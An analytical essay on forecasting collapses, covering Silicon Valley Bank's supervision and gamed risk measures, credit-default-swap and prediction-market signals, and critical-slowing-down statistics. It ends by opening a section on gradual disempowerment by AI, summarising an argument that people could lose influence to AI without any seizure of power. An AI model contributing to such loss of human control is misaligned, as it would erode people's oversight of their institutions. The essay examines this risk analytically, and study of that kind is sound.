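The bonds carried almost no risk of default, but their market price fell when interest rates rose. The held-to-maturity bonds had an average duration of 6.2 years, so a rise of one percentage point in rates reduced their market value by roughly 6%. The bank had about $90 billion of them, which made the loss more than $5 billion per point, and long-term rates rose by over two points in 2022.

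These losses barely affected the headline figures. A bank that intends to keep a bond until it matures can value it at what it cost and disclose its lower market value separately. The bank therefore appeared to have more capital than its peers while rising rates were pushing it towards insolvency. Selling some of these bonds would generally have forced it to mark the rest down to market value too.

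The model in *Failing Banks* would probably have missed the bank's failure. The bank was still reporting profits, and most of its deposits were payable on demand and so would not have counted as noncore funding. Growth was the only clear warning sign among the model's inputs, since the bank's assets had grown by 271% in three years, against 29% for the industry. But the fastest-growing fifth of modern banks are only 0.8 percentage points more likely to fail within five years than banks with middling growth, and no more likely to fail within one year.

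Verner acknowledged this gap when he discussed an earlier version of the study in American Banker's *Banks most at risk of failing share these three red flags*. He said the researchers had not accounted for the effect of rising rates on the value of long-term assets, and that bad loans seemed to matter more in the typical failure. Focusing on typical failures is reasonable in a study of 160 years, but a supervisor has to watch for unusual ones too. The two figures that mattered most here, unrealized losses and uninsured deposits, were both available in regulatory filings, but picking them out in hindsight is easier than predicting which figures will matter next time.

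### What the supervisors had written down

The Federal Reserve published its review seven weeks after the failure, along with many normally confidential documents. In the review's *Preface* (2023), the reviewers, who had not supervised the bank, acknowledge that they wrote quickly and with hindsight. The table lists some of the main entries in the record, from the review's *Executive Summary* and *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*.

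| Date | What supervisors recorded or knew |
|---|---|
| November 2021 | Six problems with how the bank managed liquidity, including unsuitable assumptions about its deposits |
| May 2022 | The board's oversight, risk management and internal audit were all inadequate |
| August 2022 | Governance downgraded to "deficient", but liquidity and capital still rated satisfactory |
| August–September 2022 | The bank's own stress tests left it short of cash by about $18 billion over 30 days and $23 billion over 90 |
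| November 2022 | The bank's interest-rate model was unreliable, predicting higher income while income fell |
| February 2023 | A briefing for the Federal Reserve Board named the bank as having "significant safety and soundness risks" |

When the bank failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers. The supervisors had seen that it was badly run, but they did not conclude that it might soon fail. In August 2022 they agreed that its safety did not appear to be threatened, because its financial results still looked good. They criticized how the bank managed its liquidity but still judged the liquidity itself adequate.

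They were also slow to act on what they had found. They spent more than seven months preparing a memorandum of understanding, an informal enforcement action meant to make the bank fix its problems, and the bank failed before they delivered it. They had postponed a detailed examination of interest-rate risk to the third quarter of 2023. Notes from a January 2023 meeting, described in the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*, show that they planned to downgrade the bank for interest-rate risk but thought its liquidity rating could go up or down.

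Meanwhile, the bank made its risk measurements look better without reducing its risks. In April 2022, when it was breaching its own limit on long-term interest-rate risk, it began assuming that depositors would leave their money in for longer, which lowered the measured risk. That October it changed its stress test in ways that reduced the cash it needed by about $13 billion. The supervisors knew about the October changes and planned to assess them in 2023. An indicator becomes less useful when the people being assessed can change how it works. The US military had done something similar when it renamed the lowest grade for Afghan units.

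The run on Silicon Valley Bank was much faster than the worst case its supervisors had examined, in which an extra $27 billion would leave within 30 days. Over $40 billion left on 9 March alone, and that plus the withdrawals expected the next day came to about 85% of the bank's deposits. Washington Mutual, by comparison, lost $19 billion over 16 days in 2008. Silicon Valley Bank's depositors were closely connected technology firms and investors who could warn one another online and move their money at once. Sixteen months passed between the first serious liquidity findings and the run, which was long enough for supervisors to make the bank raise capital or sell bonds.

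People disagree about why the supervisors didn't do more. The Federal Reserve partly blames a policy shift after 2018, when staff felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. Planned supervision hours for the bank fell by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020, while the bank grew rapidly. But a witness in testimony posted on the House Oversight Committee's website (2023) argued that the supervisors were "plenty assertive" about the wrong things, such as compliance and governance. Both explanations fit the record, and tougher supervision would have helped only if it had focused on the bonds and the uninsured deposits.

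These warning signs are less reliable if many other banks had dozens of open findings or large unrealized losses and survived.

### Forecasting crises in whole countries

Forecasters are worse at predicting national banking crises, which are rarer and more varied than bank failures. Andrew Rose and Mark Spiegel studied the 2008 crisis in more than 100 countries, using measures of its severity such as falls in output and share prices. They tested many possible causes from 2006 and earlier, including rising property prices, weak regulation and foreign debt. Hardly any predicted which countries the crisis would hit hardest. They argued that if indicators could not predict where a crisis would be most severe, there was little reason to trust them to predict when one would come.

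Robin Greenwood and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Predictable Financial Crises* (2022), which covers 42 countries since 1950. They looked for periods when credit and asset prices had both grown unusually fast over three years, either among businesses (loans and share prices) or among households (loans and house prices). After such a boom, the chance of a financial crisis within the next three years was about 40%, compared with about 7% when neither credit nor asset prices had grown quickly.

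The two results can be reconciled because the studies asked different questions. Rose and Spiegel asked how much damage each country suffered in a crisis that began mainly in the United States. A country without a credit boom could suffer badly because its exports collapsed or its banks had bought American mortgage securities. Greenwood and colleagues asked whether a country would have a financial crisis at all, and they used data from decades of crises instead of one. Their indicator can work for crises that grow out of a domestic boom but be of little use for predicting which countries a crisis abroad will hurt.

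This forecast is also much less precise than the best forecasts for individual banks. Correia and colleagues note that models based on credit and asset prices typically reach an AUC of 65 to 75% for national crises. A 40% risk over three years is about 16% a year, and six in ten alarms are not followed by a crisis within the three years. Being right four times in ten is still far better than 1 correct alarm in 14, and three years is long enough for a government to make banks raise more capital. A false alarm does only modest harm, since it leaves the country with somewhat safer banks and perhaps slower lending.

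## What market prices showed before collapses

Banks publish accounts every quarter, but investors reprice bank shares and bonds all day. Investors lose money when they are wrong, so they have a stronger reason than most scholars to look for bad news early. They also trade government debt, and more recently they have been able to bet directly on whether a president will lose office.

### How a price contains a forecast

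A credit default swap is insurance on debt. The buyer pays a yearly fee, and the seller covers the loss if the borrower defaults. Suppose the fee is 3% of the insured debt, or 300 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), and creditors expect to recover 40% of their money after a default, so a default would cost the seller the other 60%. If *s* is the fee, *R* the share recovered and *p* the yearly chance of default, a seller who just breaks even charges *s* = *p*(1 − *R*). So *p* = 0.03 / 0.6, or 5% a year, which compounds to about 23% over five years.

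That 5% is probably too high, because sellers want to make a profit. Defaults tend to come in bad times, when sellers are losing money on other things too. If half the fee is a reward for bearing this risk, the real chance of default is 2.5%.

Thin trading can also distort the price. The cost of insuring the debt of the Swiss bank Credit Suisse soared in mid-March 2023, partly because other banks had to hedge their existing exposure to it, whatever they thought of its prospects. A portfolio manager told Fortune (2023) that volumes were so thin that even small trades had a dramatic effect. The high price was a correct warning, since the Swiss authorities arranged the bank's sale to UBS within days, but nobody could have inferred a reliable probability of collapse from it.

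For large banks, the biggest problem is that investors may expect a rescue. The insurance pays only if creditors lose money. If investors think the government would protect creditors in two failures out of three, a 5% risk of default means a 15% risk of failure. Credit Suisse lost its independence, but holders of its ordinary bonds lost nothing.

### The bond market in July 1914

The most famous event that investors failed to foresee is the outbreak of the First World War, which went on to destroy the Austrian, German and Russian monarchies. The table gives government bond yields, which rise when investors sell, from *Earning from History?* (Ferguson, 2008).

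| Yield, % | 26 June | 10 July | 17 July | 24 July | 31 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 4.71 | 4.65 | 4.94 | 5.00 | 5.13 |
| Germany | 3.90 | 3.92 | 3.92 | 3.95 | 4.11 |
| Russia | 4.13 | 4.13 | 4.13 | 4.13 | 4.24 |
| Britain | 3.33 | 3.30 | 3.29 | 3.33 | 3.55 |

Gavrilo Princip assassinated Archduke Franz Ferdinand on 28 June 1914. Austrian bond yields rose by about 0.3 percentage points in the week to 17 July, before Austria sent Serbia its ultimatum, but other countries' yields barely moved until the last week of peace. By 31 July all the major stock exchanges had closed, leaving few prices available when people most wanted them.

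Investors had some reason to be calm. Ferguson notes that the crises over Morocco and the Balkans in the previous decade had hardly affected London bond prices, and none had led to a war between the great powers. But investors did no better at judging which states were fragile once the fighting had started. Judging by the few trades on record at the end of 1914, Russian bonds had lost 8.8% of their value, British bonds 9.3% and French bonds 13.2%. Of the three states, only Russia's collapsed, in 1917, and its new rulers refused to pay its debts.

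### Soviet credit: cheap, then unavailable

Western banks lent to the Soviet Union at a fixed margin over the rate that large banks paid one another. *Soviet International Finance in the Gorbachev Era* (Neu, 1991) gives the average margin as 0.92 percentage points in 1983, 0.25 in 1985–87 and 0.22 in 1989. In September 1989, when Hodnett wrote his pessimistic paper at the CIA, the Soviet foreign trade bank borrowed $100 million for five years at a margin of 0.25 points. If lenders expected to recover 40% of what they were owed after a default, that margin implies a default risk only about 0.4 percentage points a year higher than a large bank's.

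A few months later it could hardly borrow at all. A bond issue in January 1990 went badly, and in the second quarter Western banks cut their outstanding loans by $4.6 billion, or just over 10%. Neu found that loan terms had not visibly worsened beforehand, because banks stopped lending instead of charging more. The amount they lent was a better signal than the price, because new lending had been shrinking since the spring of 1989. From October 1988, Western governments had also helped arrange several of the largest loans.

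The lenders pulled out almost two years before the Soviet Union dissolved, and well before the intelligence agencies agreed that it would not survive in its present form. But they were reacting to late payments and public unrest, and were worried about whether they would be repaid. Russia took over the Soviet debt and repaid the 1990 bond in full in February 1995, according to The Moscow Times. Even a perfect forecast of repayment would therefore not have indicated that the Soviet Union was about to dissolve.

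### Tunisia and Egypt, January 2011

At the start of 2011, two weeks after Bouazizi set himself on fire, insuring Tunisian government debt cost 120 basis points a year, which implies a default risk of about 2%. By 18 January, four days after President Ben Ali fled, the cost had reached 184 basis points, according to *Tunisia Revolt Spurs Surge in Region's Credit-Default Swaps*, a Bloomberg report reposted by Bumfrey (2011).

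The Egyptian prices below come from Bumfrey, Emirates 24/7, *Sovereign risk rises again as Egypt violence worsens* and *Egyptian risk perception up again as Mubarak steps down*.

| Date in 2011 | Cost of insuring Egyptian debt, basis points |
|---|---|
| Start of January | 237 |
| 18 January | 307.5 |
| 28 January | 405 |
| 31 January (peak) | 433 |
| 10 February | 339 |
| 11 February, the day Mubarak resigned | 364 |

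The rise to 307.5 came a week before the first mass protest in Cairo. Investors who had watched Tunisia saw the risk in Egypt earlier than other forecasters did. The Siasat Daily's *Egypt Riskier Than Iraq* reports that Secretary of State Hillary Clinton still called the Egyptian government "stable" after that protest. The economists and risk analysts polled by Institutional Investor had barely changed Egypt's credit score at the end of 2010, and cut it from 51.1 to 37.4 only after Mubarak had left office.

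But the cost of insuring government debt also rose in countries whose rulers survived. Morocco's rose from 125 to 203 basis points in the same month, and its king kept his throne. Egypt's own cost had been at least as high in April 2009, during the global financial crisis, when Mubarak was in no danger. The National's *Egypt debt insurance costs down as fears ease* reported a sharp fall in early February 2011, only days before Mubarak resigned. The price alone doesn't show whether investors misjudged his chances or thought Egypt would keep paying its debts without him.

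### Lehman Brothers: worried shareholders, calm creditors

In March 2008 the US authorities helped rescue Bear Stearns, an investment bank, in a deal that protected its creditors much better than its shareholders. Macroresilience's *A Lesson From Lehman and Bear Stearns* (2013) shows that the cost of insuring the debt of Lehman Brothers, a larger rival, then fell sharply. On one day in June, Lehman's shares dropped 4.4% to a six-year low, while the cost of insuring its debt fell from 285 to 280 basis points.

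Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared Lehman's shares and bonds after adjusting for movements in the wider market. By 7 September, eight days before the bankruptcy, the shares had lost about 67% since the start of the year and the bonds only 3%. The most likely explanation is that investors saw the losses but expected the US government to protect creditors again. If so, the bond price mostly reflected a mistaken forecast of what the government would do.

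Insurance on Lehman's debt still cost 320 basis points on 8 September 2008 and reached 702 on 12 September, the last trading day before the bank filed for bankruptcy. Shareholders did not foresee the collapse either, since the shares traded above $7 on 10 September and at $0.21 on the 15th. Professional analysts did worse than shareholders. According to IESE, a Spanish business school, 65% of analysts' reports recommended buying the shares and only one firm recommended selling.

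Some traders may have known more than the dealers who quoted prices. Gehrig and Haas (2014), in *Anomalous Trading Prior to Lehman Brothers' Failure*, found that trading volume and trade size rose significantly two days before Lehman announced its final quarterly loss. The dealers seem to have noticed the danger only after the announcement.

### Silicon Valley Bank's shares and short-sellers

Silicon Valley Bank's share price fell from about $678 at the end of 2021 to $230 a year later, as interest rates rose and the technology boom ended. It then recovered to about $268 on 8 March 2023, just before the bank announced its loss. The next day, during the run, it fell 60%.

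Short-sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back more cheaply. They had borrowed 638,000 of the bank's shares at the end of January 2022 and 4 million by mid-January 2023, according to Global Trading's *Short interest can be a warning of bank collapse*. Lee (2023), *For nearly 2 months, a short seller was warning on Twitter*, reports that one of them, William Martin, began warning about the bank's balance sheet on Twitter on 18 January, seven weeks before the bank collapsed.

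By then, most short-sellers were instead reducing their bets against the bank, which fell from 6.88% of its shares in mid-January to 5.41% at the end of February, according to S&P Global (2023). They had bet against 66.8% of the shares of Silvergate, a smaller bank that served cryptocurrency firms and announced its closure on 8 March. Silvergate had been in obvious trouble since the crypto exchange FTX went bankrupt the previous November. Bank investors in general were optimistic. A week before the sell-off, regional bank shares were up more than 8% for the year, and analysts expected financial shares to rise by another 20%, according to American Banker's *Who saw it coming?*.

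Investors had noticed some of the weaknesses. Seay and Kimble (2025), in *Pricing Tail Risks*, studied 297 listed banks, leaving out those that failed. Shares had already done worse at banks with many uninsured deposits, and at banks with little capital once unrealized losses were counted. Choi, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Yorulmazer (2023), in *Contagion Effects of the Silicon Valley Bank Run*, also found that the banks whose shares fell most after Silicon Valley Bank failed had already lagged in the previous year. But Seay and Kimble found no sign that investors had priced in the danger of having both problems at once, the combination that makes a run likely.

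### Betting on events directly

Prediction markets let traders bet on a collapse itself rather than on a default. Contracts pay $1 if a stated event happens by a deadline, so a price of 20 cents suggests a 20% chance. Before the 2003 Iraq war, traders bet this way on whether Saddam Hussein would be removed. Traders now bet much larger sums on two exchanges, Polymarket and Kalshi.

Polymarket has advertised an accuracy of about 90% a month ahead. But 74% of its yes-or-no markets end in "no", so someone who always bet "no" would look accurate too. In *Whether Is Not When*, Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026) therefore used every trade up to September 2026 to measure how often traders anticipated events that happened. One day before the first public report, traders had priced only 56% of unscheduled geopolitical events at 50 cents or more, compared with all 51 central-bank decisions. The median price was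 97 cents for talks and meetings but 32 cents for military strikes.

Traders were much better at judging whether an event would happen than when. In mid-January 2026, they put the chance of a US strike on Iran by the end of the month at 78%, but none came. On 21 February, a week before the United States did strike, a contract on a strike by 28 February cost 20 cents and one on a strike by the end of the year cost 75. The day before the strike, the February contract had fallen to 7 cents. Across all the events, only about an eighth of the information in prices concerned the date.

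Fan and colleagues also tested whether prices could warn that an event would happen within seven days. With all the deadlines pooled, a cut-off low enough to catch half the events would have produced warnings that were right about 1 time in 4. That is respectable, since an event followed within a week in only 3.9% of the cases they checked. But they left out domestic politics, so these figures don't directly cover uprisings. Strikes are probably the closest comparison, since the public doesn't know the date of either in advance.

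Markets do better on elections, which have fixed dates and plenty of polls. In the 2024 US presidential race they beat every poll-based model tested in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026), though thinly traded markets on individual House districts did worse. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) found that political prices tend to stay too close to 50 cents, so a 70-cent contract a week before the outcome implied a probability of about 83%. The same correction would turn a 10-cent price into a probability of about 2%. If it also holds for contracts on the fall of governments, many low prices overstate the risk.

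Insiders could make these prices more informative. US prosecutors accuse a soldier who helped capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026 of betting on the operation beforehand. Tupikova (2026) reports in *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department* that the soldier allegedly turned $33,000 into more than $400,000. A payout that large means an average price of about 8 cents, so the bets had not alerted other traders. The case has since gone to trial, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US soldier goes on trial over $400,000 Polymarket bets on Maduro raid*. Insiders also have good reason to hide their trades. Fan and colleagues found that trades by new, large or unusually successful accounts did not improve on current prices in predicting events within the next one to three days.

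### Do markets lead or follow?

The claim that markets lead other forecasters holds best for companies whose losses build up in public accounts. Lehman's shareholders were months ahead of the analysts, and short-sellers singled out Silvergate. The claim also holds for countries that come later in a wave of uprisings, such as Egypt, once investors have seen the first government fall. It fails when investors expect a rescue, and it can't be tested for states such as Afghanistan, which had no internationally traded bonds.

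In bank runs, most wars and the first uprising in a wave, markets reacted only once the trigger was public. Investors had a low opinion of Silicon Valley Bank in 2022, but market prices did not indicate the day it would fail. A study by Thomas Chadefaux, cited by Fan and colleagues, found that bond investors generally underestimated the risk of war and were surprised when it came. Austria's bonds in July 1914 are a partial exception, perhaps because a government planned that war and plans can leak.

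Apart from Fan and colleagues' work, most of this evidence comes from famous collapses, so it doesn't show how often a plunging price was a false alarm. The price of short-term insurance on Morgan Stanley's debt also soared after Lehman failed, according to Fortune, but Morgan Stanley survived with government support.

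## Early-warning signals in time series

Market prices reflect what investors know and believe about an institution. Ecologists and climate scientists have developed a warning method that seems to require no such knowledge, because it uses only small fluctuations in a regularly measured quantity. It relies on critical slowing down, the tendency of some systems to recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. If institutions behaved this way, anyone with a long enough series of prices, deposits or protest numbers might see a collapse coming without understanding its causes.

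### A ball in a valley that grows shallower

Imagine a ball at the bottom of a valley, with a ridge on one side and a deeper valley beyond it. Gusts of wind push the ball, and the slope brings it back. If the valley slowly becomes shallower, the ball still spends most of its time near the bottom, but each gust moves it farther and it takes longer to roll back. When the valley disappears, the ball rolls into the deeper one, and restoring a little of the old valley will not bring it back.

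Near the bottom, the ball's motion follows the equation d*x* = −*λx* d*t* + *σ* d*W*. Here *x* is the ball's distance from the bottom, *λ* is the rate at which it returns, *σ* is the strength of the gusts, and d*W* is a random push that is independent of all earlier ones. Two formulas follow. The variance of *x* is *σ*²/(2*λ*), and the correlation between readings taken Δ*t* apart is e^(−*λ*Δ*t*). With *σ* = 1 and one reading per day, they give:

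| Return rate *λ*, per day | Days to recover halfway | Variance | Correlation between successive readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.61 |
| 0.2 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 0.82 |

As *λ* falls from 1.0 to 0.2, the variance rises fivefold and the correlation more than doubles. Researchers look for both because variance can also rise when *λ* hasn't changed. If the random shocks double in size while *λ* stays the same, the variance quadruples but the correlation doesn't change.

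Most of the change in *λ* and in variance comes late. Du Plessis and colleagues explain that in the most commonly studied kind of tipping point, where the valley floor and the ridge merge, *λ*² falls linearly to zero if conditions worsen steadily. If *λ* starts at 1, it is still 0.71 halfway to the tipping point, and variance has risen by only 41%. *λ* doesn't reach 0.2, where variance is five times its starting level, until 96% of the way. If the whole decline takes ten years, that is about five months before the end, and a large shock may already have tipped the system by then.

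Crowds can behave like this in theory. In Granovetter's model, turnout jumps when the spread of people's thresholds passes 12.2. If a few extra people join for an unrelated reason when the spread is 10, about a fifth of the extra turnout carries over into the next round, so the disturbance soon dies out. When the spread is 12, about seven-tenths carries over, so the disturbance lasts longer. Someone who watched the same group through many small disturbances could therefore notice the danger without knowing anyone's threshold.

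### How to look for it, and how to find it by mistake

Diks, Hommes and Wang (2018), in *Critical slowing down as an early warning signal for financial crises?*, applied the usual procedure to daily financial data. They removed the trend by subtracting a smoothed average from the logarithm of each price. They then calculated the correlation and the standard deviation within a window of 100 trading days, moving the window forward one day at a time up to the crisis. To test whether each indicator had risen, they used Kendall's *τ*. The statistic compares every pair of dates and equals 1 if the later value is always higher, −1 if always lower, and about 0 if there is no trend.

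Each step can create a false signal. Heavy smoothing leaves some of the trend in the data, which makes successive readings look alike, while light smoothing removes the slow fluctuations the researcher is looking for. Share prices are especially difficult because they wander without returning to a fixed level, so the remaining correlation depends strongly on the smoothing.

A short window gives unreliable estimates. If the true correlation is 0.37, estimates from a window of 50 readings will often fall anywhere from 0.1 to 0.6, so an apparent doubling can easily be chance. A longer window gives steadier estimates, but on average they reflect conditions half a window earlier. With a window of 250 trading days, this reduces lead time by about six months.

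The significance test is the easiest step to get wrong. Two neighbouring 100-day windows share 99 readings, so the indicator drifts smoothly up or down even when nothing has changed. If the test treats every window as independent, almost any drift will appear significant. When Diks and colleagues tried such a test on 18 trends, 17 had a p-value of practically zero, and 11 of those 17 were falling. For a fairer test, researchers create artificial series that resemble the real one but have no built-in trend, then count how many produce a *τ* at least as high. The result still depends on how they build these series.

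Record-keeping can also create false signs of slowing down. Du Plessis and colleagues warn that filling gaps, smoothing and resampling change the variance and correlation of a series. If a statistics office replaced its monthly figures with a rolling average of the latest two months, each figure would share a month with the one before, which would raise the correlation even if society had not changed.

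### Stock-market crashes and Pueblo villages

In *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions*, Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues (2016) examined three American and two European share indices before major crashes between 1929 and 2008. Variance generally rose beforehand, but the correlation between successive days showed little or no trend. In the equation's terms, *σ* had risen and *λ* had not changed. They concluded that stronger shocks had caused the crashes and that the markets had not been near a tipping point.

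Diks and colleagues reached a different conclusion about the crash of October 1987. The table shows their values of *τ* for the 200 trading days before each crisis. Slowing down should make the values in both columns positive.

| Crisis | Series | *τ* for correlation | *τ* for standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Monday, 1987 | S&P 500 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| Asian crisis, 1997 | Hang Seng | −0.29 | 0.78 |
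| Dot-com crash, 2000 | NASDAQ | −0.67 | 0.50 |
| Financial crisis, 2008 | S&P 500 | −0.64 | −0.76 |
| Financial crisis, 2008 | TED spread (a measure of credit risk) | 0.49 | −0.86 |
| Financial crisis, 2008 | VIX (expected volatility) | −0.60 | −0.74 |

Only the 1987 crash fits the theory. The two teams also disagree about the S&P 500 before the 2008 crisis. Guttal and colleagues found that its variance rose, while Diks and colleagues found that it fell.

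Different methods may explain the disagreement. Guttal and colleagues used a window of 500 days instead of 100. For 1987, they also ended their Dow Jones data at the market's peak on 25 August, while Diks and colleagues continued until 13 October, six days before the crash. An analyst working in real time can't tell which settings will prove right or when the market has peaked.

Guttal and colleagues also looked for false alarms, which makes their study more useful than one limited to crashes. In 115 years of Dow Jones data they found 16 periods of strongly rising variability. They matched nine of these signals with a crisis and counted the other seven as false alarms. But they set no limit on the time between signal and crisis, and matched a signal from 1926 with the crash of 1929 and one that began in 1995 with the crash of 2000. They also matched one with a crisis in Israel. If the crisis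 had to begin within a year of the signal, 7 of the 16 would be right, or 6 without the Israeli one. By the dates they list, the 16 periods add up to about 22 years, so the signal was present almost a fifth of the time.

The best-known evidence from a whole society concerns the Pueblo peoples of what is now the south-western United States. In 2021 the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues used the tree-ring dates of building timbers to estimate how much people built each year. They reported that Pueblo society recovered more slowly from disturbances before several of its major transformations. Several transformations in one record are better evidence than a single collapse, and building activity is a reasonable measure of a farming community's condition. But archaeologists already knew when the transformations had happened, and a window of 50 yearly readings requires 50 years of data.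 The finding supports the idea that societies can become fragile gradually, but it would be hard to use the method to warn a present-day government.

### Collapses that happened by chance

Studying only systems known to have collapsed can produce warning signals where none should exist. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, showed this with a simulated animal population. The population normally stayed near a healthy size, but it died out if a streak of bad luck took it below a threshold. They kept conditions constant, so no tipping point was approaching. They then selected the 266 runs in which the population had collapsed by chance. Variance and correlation were more likely to rise before these collapses than in the simulations as a whole.

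This happens because a stable population can cross the threshold only if many bad steps come in quick succession. Those steps are large and similar to one another, so they look like slowing down. Boettiger and Hastings count these warnings as false even though the populations did collapse, because a collapse was still unlikely at the time of the warning, when the pull back towards the healthy size was strong. In a follow-up, *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), they add that any unusually large fluctuation brings rising variance, whether or not a collapse follows.

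Fitting a model of a system approaching a tipping point gave better results, showing no deterioration in any of the 266 runs. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) found that variance and correlation can be unreliable even when the data meet the theory's assumptions.

A fair test of early-warning signals has to include systems that didn't collapse. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, compared ten honeybee colonies in northern Italy. Five were heavily infested with parasitic mites and eventually collapsed, while treatment protected the other five. Sensors recorded the temperature in each hive every 20 minutes. The table shows how well trends in three indicators separated the two groups.

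| Indicator | AUC, daily averages | AUC, 20-minute readings |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 32% | 53% |
| Rising correlation | 48% | 38% |
| Falling average temperature | 57% | 66% |

Guessing would score 50%. Ten colonies are too few for precise estimates, but variance and correlation clearly rose in many healthy hives too. Average temperature did a little better. In simulations of a colony under growing stress, the indicators became statistically reliable only after about 1,600 days (more than four years) of frequent readings, while mites can destroy a colony within one or two years.

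Proverbio and colleagues separate three questions: whether a system can slow down before it collapses, whether the available data would show this, and whether the signal distinguishes systems that will collapse from those that won't. For the bees, the answer is yes to the first and mostly no to the second, and the signal does poorly on the third. For institutions, their result suggests looking at the level of a quantity, such as deposits or desertions, before analysing its fluctuations.

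### Shocks and fast change

Slowing down can warn only of collapses in which the valley gradually disappears. *Beyond Critical Slowing Down* (Chekroun and Lucarini, 2026) lists other ways a collapse can happen. One large shock, or a chance series of smaller ones, can push the ball over the ridge even if the valley is as deep as ever. The valley can also move sideways too fast for the ball to keep up. In a simple climate model described in *Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the climate adjusts if conditions change at a rate of 0.16 but tips if they change at 0.18, even though the conditions start and end at the same values in both cases.

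The usual indicators, variance and correlation, can mislead when change is fast. *Koopman Early Warning Signals for Bifurcation and Rate-Induced Tipping* (Nathaniel, Roesch and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which both indicators rose in runs that tipped and in runs that didn't. The paper proposes fitting a model of the system and its changing conditions, then measuring how much of the system's behaviour the model fails to capture. This measure was better at separating the runs that tipped from those that didn't. The paper also reports signals before real events, including a 1996 power blackout in western North America, but these examples all ended in a transition, so they can't show how often the new indicator raises false alarms.

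Slower recovery from small disturbances may not precede bank runs. In Goldstein and Pauzner's model, depositors have no reason to withdraw until the bank's health falls below their cutoff, and then they all withdraw, so there are no small runs beforehand to recover from. A coup is also more like a sudden shock than a gradual loss of stability, although a government may have become easier to overthrow over many years.

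### When one collapse causes another

A system can also tip because another has tipped. In a climate example from Fang and colleagues, melting Arctic sea ice weakens Atlantic currents, which reduces rainfall over South America and speeds up the decline of the Amazon forest.

*Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues, 2025) simulates a slow system that influences a faster one. In one version, the slow system puts pressure on the fast one only while the slow system is collapsing, so the fast system's earlier fluctuations show no sign of its own coming collapse. Forecasts of that collapse were no better than chance until the slow system began to collapse, which left little time for warning. When the slow system influenced the fast one throughout, in proportion to the slow system's state, forecasts for the fast system had some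 skill, though less than forecasts for the slow one.

Najibullah's government in Afghanistan is a rough parallel. It survived while Soviet supplies arrived, then fell within months after they stopped. Even perfect data on its army's recovery from small defeats might have shown nothing unusual in the summer of 1991, because the danger came from Moscow. A forecaster therefore has to know what an institution depends on, which the time series alone will not show.

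### From a trend to a decision

A rising indicator doesn't show when a collapse will come. To forecast whether one will happen by a fixed date, Ashwin and colleagues draw a straight line through recent estimates of *λ*², extend it to that date, and predict a collapse if it falls below a chosen cut-off. In an idealized simulation with steadily growing pressure, this worked well over short periods, but even there its forecasting skill dropped quickly over longer ones. The method did much worse when the pressure could also ease, because it sometimes predicted collapses that never came. A government that makes concessions in time could cause the same kind of false alarm.

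More complicated methods may help. Neural networks trained on simulated collapses can sometimes give earlier warnings, but Du Plessis and colleagues note that they are prone to false alarms on unfamiliar data. Chekroun and Lucarini recommend combining several indicators. In their climate model, as a warm Earth approached a global freeze, cold extremes became more persistent than warm ones, which indicated both that a shift was approaching and that it would be toward cold.

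Whatever the method, someone must decide how strong a signal justifies action. One common measure is informedness, the share of collapses caught minus the share of survivors wrongly flagged. It does not depend on how rare collapses are. This is useful for comparing methods, but it can lead to a bad choice of cut-off. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 institutions will collapse within a year:

| Cut-off | Collapses caught | False alarms | Informedness |
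|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 16 | 196 | 0.60 |
| Strict | 10 | about 20 | 0.48 |

The sensitive cut-off has the higher informedness. It detects six more collapses but produces about 182 more alarms that need a response. If each response costs more than about a thirtieth of the loss it could prevent, the strict cut-off is better. Proverbio and colleagues note that even an unreliable alert could help beekeepers if it came a month early and let them take preventive action.

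Du Plessis and colleagues explain that a system that has crossed a tipping point can sometimes return if the pressure eases quickly enough afterwards. A government that guarantees deposits in the first hours of a bank run is attempting something similar. In such cases, people can still act usefully after the crossing, but only if they can decide and act very quickly.

### Which social data would qualify?

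Du Plessis and colleagues set out the assumptions behind the method for climate data. Applied to institutions, and combined with the problems above, they suggest that a series is suitable only if it meets these conditions:

- The quantity returns to a normal level after small disturbances, and worsening conditions would eventually make that level unstable. It is disputed, for example, whether gradual disempowerment by AI would have such a tipping point.
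- Conditions worsen steadily, and slowly compared with the time that recovery takes.
- The disturbances are small, independent of one another and roughly constant in strength.
- Readings are frequent enough to catch the recovery. If *λ* is 0.2 a day, daily readings have a correlation of 0.82, weekly readings 0.25 and monthly readings practically zero.
- There are hundreds of readings, and nobody has changed how they are made.
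- Comparable series exist for institutions that survived.

Few social time series have enough readings, measured consistently, for this method. A bank that declines for five years files only 20 quarterly reports, and Silicon Valley Bank changed the assumptions behind its risk measurements. Yearly ratings of governments have far too few readings. Daily deposits at several hundred banks, including sound ones, would be a better test of the method because small disturbances are frequent and every failure has a date. The method would still have to predict bank failures better than simpler indicators do, such as low profits and reliance on expensive funding.

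## How gradual disempowerment by AI would work and whether it has a tipping point

Researchers can check proposed warning signs of bank failure against thousands of past cases, but no society has yet lost its influence to AI, so the search for warning signs of that has to start from a theory of how it would happen. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues give the fullest one in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that people could permanently lose influence over their economies, cultures and states even if AI improves only in small steps and no AI system ever tries to seize power.

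### Why institutions serve people, and why they might stop

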